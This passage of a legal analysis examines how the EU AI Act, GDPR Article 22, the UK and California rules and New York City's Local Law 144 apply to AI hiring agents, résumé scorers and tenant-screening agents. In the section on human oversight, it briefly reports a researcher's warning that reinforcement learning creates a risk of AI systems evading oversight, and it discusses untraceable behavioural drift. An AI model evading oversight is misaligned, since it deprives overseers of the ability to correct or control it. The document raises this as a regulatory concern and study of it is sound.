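The landlord's case is different because Annex III does not list tenant selection. It does list evaluating creditworthiness, which the European Commission describes as a person's ability and willingness to pay for a service or repay credit. The Commission also says that credit scores can control access to essential services, including housing. The landlord's use is therefore probably high-risk if the agent judges from payslips and payment history whether applicants will pay the rent, but probably not if it selects tenants by move-in date and number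 of pets.

An agent told only to find good tenants might use either method, and the landlord might not know which. Schnurr considers Article 25 poorly suited to an agent whose effective purpose emerges from its own behaviour, because the rule was designed for people who deliberately put a system to a new use. The landlord at least chose to use the agent on tenants. When an agent is connected to a whole company's files, there may be no comparable decision.

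Staff can also start using a system in a high-risk way gradually. Schnurr describes a company that gives all employees a general assistant. HR staff start by summarising CVs, and some go on to compare candidates' skills and experience systematically. Schnurr argues that a low threshold would turn many ordinary customers into providers. His series has support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in this question, but the concern about small employers is reasonable regardless. Still, systematically comparing candidates looks much like the evaluation that Annex III covers, whether or not management approved it. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25.

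### What high-risk status changes

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, control the quality of its data, prepare technical documentation and complete the conformity assessment before sale. The system must record events automatically, allow human oversight, and be accurate, robust and secure. These requirements apply to both the résumé scorer and the hiring agent, but they are harder to meet for an agent.

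The two systems may need different logs, for example. A record of the score and the data behind it may explain why the résumé scorer ranked someone low. An investigator might need the whole sequence of searches, tool calls and messages to find out why the hiring agent closed a file.

Article 14 requires human oversight that suits the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its output, disregard it and stop the system. An agent may act before they can intervene, for example by sending a rejection email, which can't be taken back once the applicant has read it. Nannini and colleagues suggest setting oversight for each action, using information such as the model's confidence and who is affected. An agent could then send interview reminders without approval but need approval before rejecting someone. They also warn that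 reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, creates a risk that the system will evade oversight.

For security, Nannini and colleagues favour limiting an agent's permissions outside the language model, so that the model's output cannot override the limits. They report that a draft European cybersecurity standard gives the example of an email agent that needs permission to read messages but not to send or delete them. Those permissions would suit an agent that sorts a mailbox, but the hiring agent has to write to candidates, so its provider would need to control which messages it may send.

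Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs. If they use an Annex III system to make or support decisions about people, they must also tell those people that they are using it.

The Act's prohibitions still apply to agents that are not high-risk, as does the Article 50 duty to tell people they are dealing with AI. Article 50 also requires providers to add machine-readable marks to generated content, and deployers to disclose deepfakes and certain AI-generated publications on matters of public interest, according to a Commission statement carried by PubAffairs Bruxelles, *Commission opens consultation on draft guidelines for AI transparency obligations*. A rejected tenant could therefore learn that AI wrote the landlord's emails but not that it also drew up the shortlist.

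Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postponed the high-risk requirements, appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The European Commission gives the new dates as follows:

- **Annex III uses**, such as recruitment and credit scoring: 2 December 2027, instead of 2 August 2026.
- **Annex I products**, such as medical devices: 2 August 2028, instead of 2 August 2027.

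The legislators attributed the delay to late technical standards and unprepared national authorities. Systems on the market by a cut-off date are exempt from the requirements unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. Agent makers often replace models and add tools, so many may not keep this exemption for long.

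### Agents that change after their assessment

A high-risk system needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the intended purpose. If someone other than the provider makes the change, they become the provider of the modified system. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them.

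Schnurr illustrates the rule with a retailer that buys a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer later uses it to evaluate staff for promotion, feeds it attendance data and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Together, these changes are likely to be a substantial modification. It is harder to say whether a substantial modification occurs if the retailer only adjusts the scoring weights through the vendor's settings, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model.

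Changes to an agent that could matter include new tools, new data sources and revised system prompts, which are its standing instructions. A change in one system can also affect others. Schnurr imagines a hospital where an update improves a tool that estimates surgical risk, but the tool's new scores make a separate warning system on the wards less reliable, even though nobody has modified that system. The update might be permissible on its own.

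An agent's behaviour can also change without an update, for example as it accumulates memories and responds to feedback. Nannini and colleagues call this runtime behavioural drift. They conclude that high-risk agents with untraceable drift "cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act". The difficulty is distinguishing adaptation that the provider anticipated from a substantial modification. To rely on the allowance for learning systems, a provider has to set limits on change in advance and know whether the agent has stayed within them. A provider that can't trace the drift can't tell whether the original assessment still covers the agent.

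A high-risk agent might still be able to comply if its provider fixed the model version, restricted the agent's memory, recorded every tool call and regularly repeated the original tests. These measures would make some agents less useful, and a complete log of actions still might not explain why an agent's behaviour had shifted. It is also debatable whether an agent that has only accumulated memories has undergone a "change" under Article 3(23) or is operating as designed. No authority will have to decide this for a recruitment agent before the requirements apply in December 2027.

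Schnurr suggests periodically checking whether many small updates, each harmless alone, have together become a substantial change. The same check could be useful for drift, but only if the provider kept enough evidence to compare the agent's current behaviour with the behaviour it originally assessed.

Providers will look to technical standards for more precise instructions, because a system that follows a standard cited in the Official Journal is presumed to comply. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, concluded in its 2025 analysis that the standards under development "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents" (quoted in Nannini and colleagues).

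Nannini and colleagues are somewhat more optimistic, replying that the draft standards do deal with agents within their own subjects, and that the risk-management draft requires providers to consider a system's autonomy and adaptiveness. However, they acknowledge that important research on attacks against agents arrived too late for the cybersecurity draft, and that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026. The Commission's draft guidelines have since addressed how to classify linked actions, but they leave the question of how a high-risk agent can meet the requirements to later guidance.

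## Decisions made without meaningful human involvement

Data protection law's special rules on automated decisions depend on what the human reviewer does, unlike the EU AI Act's high-risk category. The rules may apply to a hiring agent's rejections if a recruiter only clicks to approve them, but not if the recruiter takes a real part in each one. This human involvement test goes back to at least 1978, when France restricted decisions about people that rested solely on an automated profile. A 1995 EU directive required a similar rule in every member state, and the GDPR replaced that directive in 2018.

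### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's examples are the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention.

The EU's highest court treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody complains, although the article is worded as a right. An organisation may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it with safeguards, or the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

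The organisation must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved. In a 2025 case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, the same court held that disclosing a complex formula was not enough and that people must be able to understand which of their data the company used and how. A company that relies on an agent would have to explain a whole series of searches and tool calls in this way.

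The GDPR doesn't specify how much a person must contribute before a decision stops being "solely" automated. Guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 partly answer this question. Human oversight must be more than a token gesture. The person responsible must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

### When a score is already the decision

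The leading case is the Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency. SCHUFA estimates how likely people are to repay a loan by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. After it sent a lender negative information about a woman the judgment calls OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions. The data protection authority in Hesse declined to order SCHUFA to do more, and OQ went to court.

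Under SCHUFA's argument, OQ could not have obtained the information from either SCHUFA or the lender. SCHUFA had it but said it took no decision, and the lender, which did take the decision, generally wouldn't have the information. The Court of Justice of the EU relied on this gap when it refused to treat the score as a mere preparatory step.

Article 22 covers automated decisions. The GDPR doesn't define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling. Whether the score affected people significantly depended on what lenders did with it, and the German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Where a lender "draws strongly" on a score, producing the score is itself an automated decision. The agency then needs one of the article's three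 exceptions, and the judges left it to the German court to check whether national law provided one.

This changes the human involvement test considerably, because a loan officer may well have been involved between the score and the refusal. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, a legal commentary, reads the judgment as applying even then, because loan officers followed the score in almost every case. Verfassungsblog (2023), an academic blog on constitutional law, points out that the outcome rests on a factual finding about how lenders behaved. A bank whose staff often lend to people with poor scores could get a different answer. The judgment gives no percentage at which reliance on the score counts as strong.

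It is also unclear how far the reasoning applies within a single company. The gap that worried the judges arose because the scorer and the lender were separate businesses, whereas an employer that runs both the agent and the review has all the information. Still, an applicant is no better off when a recommendation that nobody questioned comes from inside the firm, so the point about reliance should still apply.

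Agents often call tools that other companies supply, which raises the SCHUFA problem again. If a hiring agent uses an outside company's tool to rate each candidate and drops everyone below 60, the rating might be a decision by that company as well as a step in the agent's run. The company may not know about the cut-off.

### The proposed amendments

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital laws. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian labour in Brussels, objected that the proposal would move away from the general ban and make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, also described a shift away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, and the European Data Protection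 Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, wanted to keep the prohibition, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

Member states' governments moved towards the critics' position. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, describes a compromise that keeps the prohibition and its limited exemptions. The main change, set out in the draft text in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), dated June, would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A bank could therefore call automated lending "necessary" for a loan contract even if it employs loan officers. Under the draft, companies should also choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated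 methods.

None of this is law yet, so Article 22 is unchanged. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks could start only once the European Parliament had agreed its own position. Turki (2026) was still calling the changes proposals in mid-November, in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*. The contract amendment would widen an exception but would not change what counts as human involvement.

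### The newer versions in the UK and California

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the country's inherited version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling. Ministers can make regulations specifying what counts as meaningful involvement in particular cases, which would let them deal with agents without a new Act.

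The UK also loosened its rules for decisions made without meaningful human involvement. Organisations may generally automate significant decisions if they tell people about them, let them make representations and contest the outcome, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter, prohibition-style rules remain mainly for decisions that use sensitive data, such as data about health or religion. A British employer therefore has less reason than a French one to insist that its recruiter took part in a decision.

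California's privacy regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, went further in describing what the human must do. Its regulations cover technology that processes personal information and uses computation to replace human decision-making, or substantially replace it. A business avoids the second category only if a human reviewer:

- knows how to interpret the output and use it to make the decision;
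- reviews and analyses the output together with any other relevant information;
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

The rules apply to significant decisions about lending and other financial services, housing, education, work and health care. Businesses already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply. They must then notify people before using it, explain on request how it worked in their case and, with exceptions, let them opt out. For example, a business need not offer an opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human who can overturn the decision.

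The agency's earlier draft, proposed in November 2024, was much broader. It covered technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making, meaning that a person uses its output as a key factor. This would have included a scoring tool whose output a recruiter weighed heavily, even if the recruiter also studied each application carefully. The agency dropped that wording in 2025. According to the news site CalMatters, the agency predicted that its revisions would release 90% of the businesses originally required to comply. The revisions also removed rules on behavioural advertising, so the narrower definition may explain only part of that figure.

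California's abandoned draft resembles tests elsewhere that depend on how much the output influences the decision, such as New York City's weighting test for hiring tools and Colorado's "materially influence" standard. California's final rule instead depends on the quality of the human review. A business can control that more easily, since it can train reviewers and give them authority but can't easily stop a number on the screen from swaying them.

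### Forty steps and one approval

Nannini and colleagues list Article 22 among the provisions that recruitment agents trigger. With such an agent, a person may approve a result after forty steps that nobody saw, or approve a whole batch of results with one click.

Suppose a hiring agent proposes 300 rejections and a reviewer has two hours to approve them. That leaves 24 seconds for each proposal, or 0.6 seconds per step if the agent took forty steps to reach each one. Reading an application properly and checking the agent's reasons might take five minutes. At that pace, the reviewer would finish 24 of the 300 cases in two hours, and reviewing them all would take 25 hours.

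A reviewer who checks 300 applicants in two hours has 24 seconds for each. That can be enough to confirm that a lorry driver lacks the required licence, but not to judge whether ten years in a related trade makes up for a missing qualification, or to notice that the agent misread a date on the third page. California's second requirement is that the reviewer analyse the output and other relevant information, and an employer would struggle to show that this happened for all 300 applicants. Approving the batch with one click would be even harder to defend, because the reviewer would have approved the agent's general method without considering any particular applicant.

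Slower review doesn't help applicants the agent rejects before a reviewer sees them. If 2,000 people apply and the agent discards 1,700 before making any proposals, the reviewer plays no part in those 1,700 rejections, even if they spend an hour on each of the remaining 300 applicants. Whether a decision was solely automated therefore has to be determined for each applicant. An employer could truthfully call its process "human-approved" even though no human was involved in most of its rejections.

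An investigator might start by checking how often the reviewer disagrees with the agent. If the reviewer changes three of the 300 proposals, the employer has followed the agent 99% of the time, which looks like the reliance in SCHUFA. But a low rate of disagreement could also mean the agent was usually right. The employer could get better evidence by inserting proposals it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches, as long as it withdraws any the reviewer misses before anyone receives a rejection.

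### Does the test reward token review?

A company that fully automates its decisions has to comply with Article 22, but a rival that runs identical software and pays someone to press a button may try to avoid the prohibition, the right to contest and the duty to explain. The cheapest way to respond to the rule is therefore to hire a reviewer who changes nothing. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, the survey of 41 policies, adds a second objection, that people often cannot perform the oversight these policies require, so requiring it can lend legitimacy to faulty systems.

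Having a person simply approve the software's output generally does not satisfy the law. The 2018 guidelines, the UK Act and California's three requirements all set conditions for human review, and courts have enforced this principle. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the cases. The court found that Uber hadn't shown that the employees' role was much more than symbolic, and treated the deactivations as automated decisions.

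This reply is right about what the law requires, but inadequate review is hard to prove. A rejected applicant gets the same email whether a recruiter spent ten minutes on the file or none, and a company that believes its review was adequate won't send the notice that would prompt a challenge. Applicants usually have to use their right of access to find out how their file was reviewed. According to a European Trade Union Institute study reported by Turki, the Digital Omnibus would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. If access requests became harder to make, token review would become harder to detect, even if Article 22 stayed the same.

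Agents could make human involvement easier to prove in one respect, since their software can record when a proposal appeared, which documents the reviewer opened and how long the reviewer took to respond. A regulator would learn more from these records than from a signed paper file. The human involvement test would be considerably stronger if companies had to keep the records and, where they claimed human involvement, describe that involvement to the people affected.

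### What the authorities have said about agents

In its January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO expects agents to increase the amount of automated decision-making as they take over more complex tasks. It holds organisations responsible for the data protection compliance of the agents they develop or use. It also warns against setting an agent's purposes too broadly. If the purposes are so broad that a company can't say what its agent decides, it also can't say whether a person took part in those decisions. The report explores how the technology may develop and is not formal guidance on how many approvals a series of actions needs.

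According to Nannini and colleagues, the EDPS describes agentic AI as systems that act with limited human interaction to fulfil goals rather than isolated tasks. This description doesn't settle whether Article 22 applies, because an agent can search and sort for hours without supervision and then leave one decision to a person who has enough time and evidence to make it properly. The EDPS's separate 2025 paper on human oversight of automated decisions is more useful here, because it examines common assumptions about how people monitor such systems and considers many of them too optimistic. Neither authority has said how to divide an agent's run into decisions, though that division determines where meaningful human involvement must occur.

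### The five test systems

| Test system | GDPR and UK Act | California |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé scorer | Yes, if recruiters merely follow the ranking | Yes, if the recruiter's review fails any of the three requirements |
| Hiring agent | Yes, when it closes files without real review | Yes, on the same condition |
| Benefits rule engine | Yes | No, because a public office runs it |
| Trading agent | No, because it makes no decisions about people | No, for the same reason |
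| General office agent | Yes, if the landlord adopts its choices without real review | Yes, but only for larger landlords |

These rules differ most from the AI Act in how they treat the benefits rule engine. Article 22 of the GDPR refers to automated processing and doesn't require the software to learn, infer or count as AI. It covers twenty lines of code that refuse a claim after comparing the claimant's income with a fixed limit, if no official takes a real part in the decision. The claimant would get the same protection if the office used a language model. A member state can authorise such refusals by law, but it must then provide safeguards, including a way to reach a human. California's privacy law applies to businesses, not public agencies, so a claimant there would have to rely on other laws.

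Whether the résumé scorer is covered can change without any change to the software. In a quiet month, a recruiter may read every application and often depart from the ranking. When 3,000 applications arrive in a week, the same recruiter may interview the top twenty and reject the rest unread. The hiring agent is a clearer case because it closes files itself, although its failure to find someone who never applied may be hard to call a significant decision.

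These rules would not apply to the trading agent even if it traded alone, so the trader's click makes no difference. ESMA, the EU's securities regulator, likewise does not accept that human approval exempts a system from the rules on algorithmic trading.

Responsibility for the general office agent falls mainly on the landlord, who decides to use it to screen tenants. A landlord who reads the five shortlisted applications and picks one has taken a real part in that choice, but may have had no part in rejecting the other sixty applicants. Under the GDPR, those sixty could ask for an explanation, which only the agent's records can provide.

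## New York City's automated employment decision tool

Whether New York City's law on hiring software applies depends on how much weight an employer gives to the software's output, not on how carefully a person reviews it. New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) regulates the "automated employment decision tool" (AEDT). An employer or employment agency may use an AEDT to screen people only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year and the candidates have received notice. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023. It was the first jurisdiction in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithmic systems, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded.

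### The four parts of the definition

Software is an AEDT if it meets four conditions:

1. It derives from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence".
2. It issues a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation.
3. An employer uses that output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".
4. The decision is an employment decision, which means screening candidates for a job or employees for promotion in the city.

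*Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, confirms that screening covers the assessment of candidates at any stage, even early in recruitment or when a person makes the final choice. The law applies only to candidates who have applied for a specific position, so it does not cover scanning a bank of résumés, contacting potential candidates or inviting applications.

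The law also excludes tools that neither support such decisions nor materially affect people, and it gives spam filters, calculators, spreadsheets and databases as examples. An employer that ran a trained ranking model inside a spreadsheet would struggle to rely on this exclusion.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies that the techniques must generate a prediction, such as a candidate's likelihood of success, or a classification, such as a grouping by skill. A computer must also "at least in part" identify the inputs, their relative importance and any other parameters, to make the result more accurate. A points scheme written by recruiters therefore falls outside the law. The case for covering logistic regression is stronger than under the EU AI Act, because the city's law names statistical modelling and the computer sets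 the weight of each input. An employer could still object that its staff chose every input.

Under the rules, "simplified output" includes tags and rankings, but not interview transcripts or résumés converted from PDFs. The rules don't mention summaries, which language models now write easily. A neutral summary of someone's career is probably not a simplified output, since it doesn't predict or classify anything. If the summary calls the candidate a good fit, it contains a prediction under the rules.

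### How the 2023 rules narrowed the law

The rules limit the phrase "substantially assist" to cases where an employer relies solely on the simplified output, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors, including a human decision. Without this limit, the phrase could cover any score that gives a recruiter real help.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation to auditors, gives an example of each. In the first, résumé software alone determines who gets an interview. In the second, the software's score counts for more than the scores people give. In the third, staff choose ten applicants to interview, and the software then removes those who are not a "good fit".

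The weighting test produces some odd results:

| Weight of the software's score | Weight of the other criteria | Does the weighting test cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% and 30% | Yes |
| 30% | 35% and 35% | No |
| 40% | 60% | No |
| 50% | 50% | No |
| Two scores at 20% each | 30% and 30% | Not on a literal reading |

A score worth 40% falls under the law if an interview and a work sample count for 30% each. If the employer merges the two into one criterion worth 60%, the law no longer covers the score, even though it has the same influence on the result. An employer could also split the software's output into a "skills" score and a "fit" score, so that neither outweighs any other criterion.

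The law firm Fisher Phillips, in an article on state bills that would close this gap, says the city's law applies only when a tool plays the predominant role, which would exempt employers whose human managers play that role. This summary is useful but not quite accurate. If two managers' ratings count for 30% each and a tool's score counts for 40%, people control 60% of the result, but the law still covers the tool.

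A score's assigned weight can also differ from its actual influence on the ranking. Suppose the software's score is worth 30% and ranges from 50 to 90 out of 100, while managers' ratings on two other criteria, worth 35% each, range only from 78 to 82. The software's score can change a candidate's total by up to 12 points, but the managers' ratings together can change it by only 2.8. The software largely determines the ranking but doesn't meet the weighting test.

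Some of these employers would still come under the rule on sole reliance. If an employer discards everyone who scores below 60 before a manager looks at the rest, the score is the only factor in those rejections, however little it counts later.

### Who judges the weights

Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet the definition, and the law provides no formal way to challenge their conclusion. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers can use identical models and have different duties because they give the output different weights. Applicants can't see those weights, and a recruiter who glances at a ranking while reading a résumé may never have assigned percentages to either.

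Companies commonly judge for themselves whether a rule applies to them, and an employer knows its own hiring process best. This causes more trouble under New York City's law because the law relies on employers to publish their own audits. An employer that decides the law doesn't cover it publishes nothing, so outsiders have no document to question.

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection advises employers to consult experts on whether a tool uses a listed technique. It also advises them to record which electronic tools they used, how they used them and what other methods they applied. An investigator could use those records to compare the stated weights with actual decisions, instead of depending largely on what recruiters remember.

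### Résumé scorers, hiring agents and office agents

The résumé scorer is an automated employment decision tool if it learned its weights from data and the employer uses its ranking in one of the three ways. A recruiter who interviews the top twenty candidates and rejects the rest without reading their résumés relies solely on the ranking. The law does not cover the same scorer if the recruiter gives its ranking less weight than experience and a written test.

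The hiring agent probably qualifies as an AEDT when it closes applicants' files by itself. To close a file, it must first classify the applicant as one to drop, and a classification is a simplified output even if an employer might argue otherwise because the agent shows no score. The rules also give the example of an AEDT that screens résumés and schedules interviews, so a tool can still qualify if it carries out tasks after the screening.

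If the agent runs on a large language model, an employer could raise a second objection, that training tuned the model's parameters to predict text rather than job performance, whereas the rules refer to improving the accuracy of "the prediction or classification". This objection would probably fail, because the model still determines which parts of a résumé matter and the law names artificial intelligence. The department's 2023 rules and answers don't mention agents or language models, so both conclusions rest on the general wording.

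The law does not cover the agent's earlier searches and messages, because the people it contacts have not yet applied. But the search alone would probably make the agent high-risk under the European Commission's draft guidelines.

The general office agent is not an AEDT when the landlord uses it to shortlist tenants, because tenants are not candidates for employment. The benefits rule engine and the trading agent are not AEDTs either, because neither is used to assess candidates for employment. If an employer used the office agent to rank job applicants, the three situations in the rules would apply to it as they do to specialised software, however its maker advertised it. The employer would have to arrange the audit, because the law places no duty on the vendor.

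### What a bias audit measures

The auditor must be independent, which excludes anyone who helped develop or use the tool or who has a financial interest in the employer or vendor. The employer must post a summary of the audit results on its website. It must also notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. The notice must explain how to request a different selection process if one is available, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. Fines go up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

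The hospital group NYU Langone Health objected to the waiting period in a public comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*. The group had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year and feared that the delay would prolong staff shortages. The department largely removed the problem in later answers, which allow an employer to post one general notice on its website and, after ten business days, use the tool for any job, regardless of when it advertises the job.

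The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio. For a tool that selects people, the auditor divides each group's selection rate by the rate of the group with the highest. In an example from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, 667 of 1,390 men and 555 of 1,181 women move forward:

- selection rate for men: 667 ÷ 1,390 = 48.0%
- selection rate for women: 555 ÷ 1,181 = 47.0%
- impact ratio for women: 47.0 ÷ 48.0 = 0.98

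The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of these with sex. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests that a practice deserves investigation. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so it allows an employer with a ratio of 0.5 to publish the result and keep using the tool, though the employer may be breaking other laws against discrimination.

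Small groups make the ratio unstable. In the same example, 7 of 17 Native American women move forward, which gives a ratio of 0.79 against the rate for white men. If one more had moved forward, the ratio would have been 0.90. The rules let auditors omit the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as long as they publish the group's size and its rate. *Null Compliance* found that published audits omitted 20% of ratios for this reason, mostly those for indigenous groups.

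If a tool gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, but men have the 20 highest scores. The impact ratio is 1.00, but an employer that interviews the top 20 will interview no women.

### Auditing the hiring agent

Although the hiring agent shows no score, an auditor can compute selection rates from its records of whose files it closed and whose interviews it booked. The main obstacle to an audit is that the employer may not have data on applicants' sex and race, which the department doesn't allow auditors to infer from names or other details.

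Deciding which step to measure is harder, because the rules define selection as moving forward in the hiring process but don't specify which step counts when one tool performs several. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and the agent screens them in three steps, keeping 80% of the remaining men and 72% of the remaining women each time. Each step has an impact ratio of 0.90, but 512 men and 373 women remain at the end, so the ratio for the whole process is 0.73. An auditor should therefore measure the whole run as well as the separate steps, which the rules allow because they set only minimum requirements.

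Some differences in treatment don't appear in selection rates. An agent might answer one applicant within an hour and another after four days, or ask some people for extra documents. Applicants who give up or take another job in the meantime may look like voluntary withdrawals in the data.

The largest gap in the audit is that it leaves out people who never apply. Suppose the agent finds 400 suitable men and 400 suitable women online and invites 60 of the men and 20 of the women to apply. All 80 apply, and the agent books interviews with 30 men and 10 women. Half of each group's applicants get an interview, so the audit reports a ratio of 1.00. But among everyone the agent found, 7.5% of the men and 2.5% of the women get an interview, a ratio of 0.33. An auditor could follow the rules exactly and miss this disparity, because the rules don't count the women the agent never contacted as candidates.

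The rules on data also suit a fixed scorer better than an agent. An employer using a tool for the first time may rely on an audit based on other employers' data. But an agent's behaviour depends on its instructions, so results from a bank that told the agent to prefer graduates reveal little about a shop that told it to prefer people free at weekends. An audit also remains valid for a year, and under the audit rules the employer doesn't need a new one if the vendor replaces the underlying model.

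### What the compliance figures show

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators at Cornell University looked for public signs of compliance in October and November 2023. The researchers drew 391 employers at random from a list made up mostly of firms that had hired recent Cornell graduates. Students spent up to 30 minutes searching each employer's website and its profiles on two job sites. They found bias audits from 18 employers (5%) and notices from 13 (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

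These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law. An employer may have published no audit because it doesn't use an AEDT, or because it decided that its tool falls outside the definition. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they couldn't see notices that employers sent only to applicants. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the others are violating the law.

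The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. This fits the criticism that the definition lets employers avoid the law too easily, but some of the 23 may not have used such software at all. The employers' websites give better evidence of confusion about the definition. One employer published a bias audit with a disclaimer that its tool was not an AEDT. Others told applicants that they did not rely solely on such tools, which is not enough to exempt an employer from the law.

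Other findings point to weak enforcement. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violated the rule. Several auditors had clients whose tools fell within the definition but who paid for an audit and then withheld it. These clients may have considered a possible fine cheaper than publishing evidence that rejected applicants could use in court.

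The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. They also made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls about AEDTs never reached the department. The department received only two complaints in the period, according to the news site Hoodline (2026).

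*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, explains that the 32 companies came from publications by Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union that had identified companies with published bias audits, not from a sample of the city's employers. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the department checked audits poorly, but it provides no evidence about employers that had decided the law did not apply to them.

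The Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) notes the Comptroller's finding that the department did not consistently ask the city's technology office for help determining whether tools qualified as AEDTs. To apply the definition, an investigator must find out both how a vendor built a model and how a recruiter used it, and a consumer protection agency may need help with the first.

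To measure how many employers the definition excludes, an investigator would have to choose employers at random, obtain records of their tools and weights, and classify each tool. *Null Compliance* read the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively, but the Comptroller's audit concluded that the department had this power and rarely used it. Stricter enforcement would expose employers that hide an audit or misjudge their weights. It wouldn't affect an employer that truthfully reports weighting a tool's score at 30% and two other criteria at 35% each.

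### Enforcement and proposals in 2026

The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, according to Timko and Schmidt. It agreed to consult the technology office and to use a wider range of methods, including demonstrations of tools. It declined to study why complaints were rare or to set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints. It also saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, but two complaints in two years are a poor basis for that view because most applicants can't tell whether an employer used an AEDT.

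Enforcement may become stricter under Sam Levine, a former federal consumer protection official who now runs the department. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from November, reports that the department has more money and staff, a new research and analytics division, and an early focus on algorithmic decision-making. The firm advises companies to inventory their automated employment decision tools. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October that the city is also emphasising enforcing existing laws.

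Council members have focused on study and oversight. A bill introduced in May 2026 would create an office with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement, according to Hoodline. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) requires a study of how algorithmic tools and AEDTs affect employees, and it uses the 2021 definition unchanged. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's public page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still refers employers to the original law, the 2023 rules and the answers to common questions.

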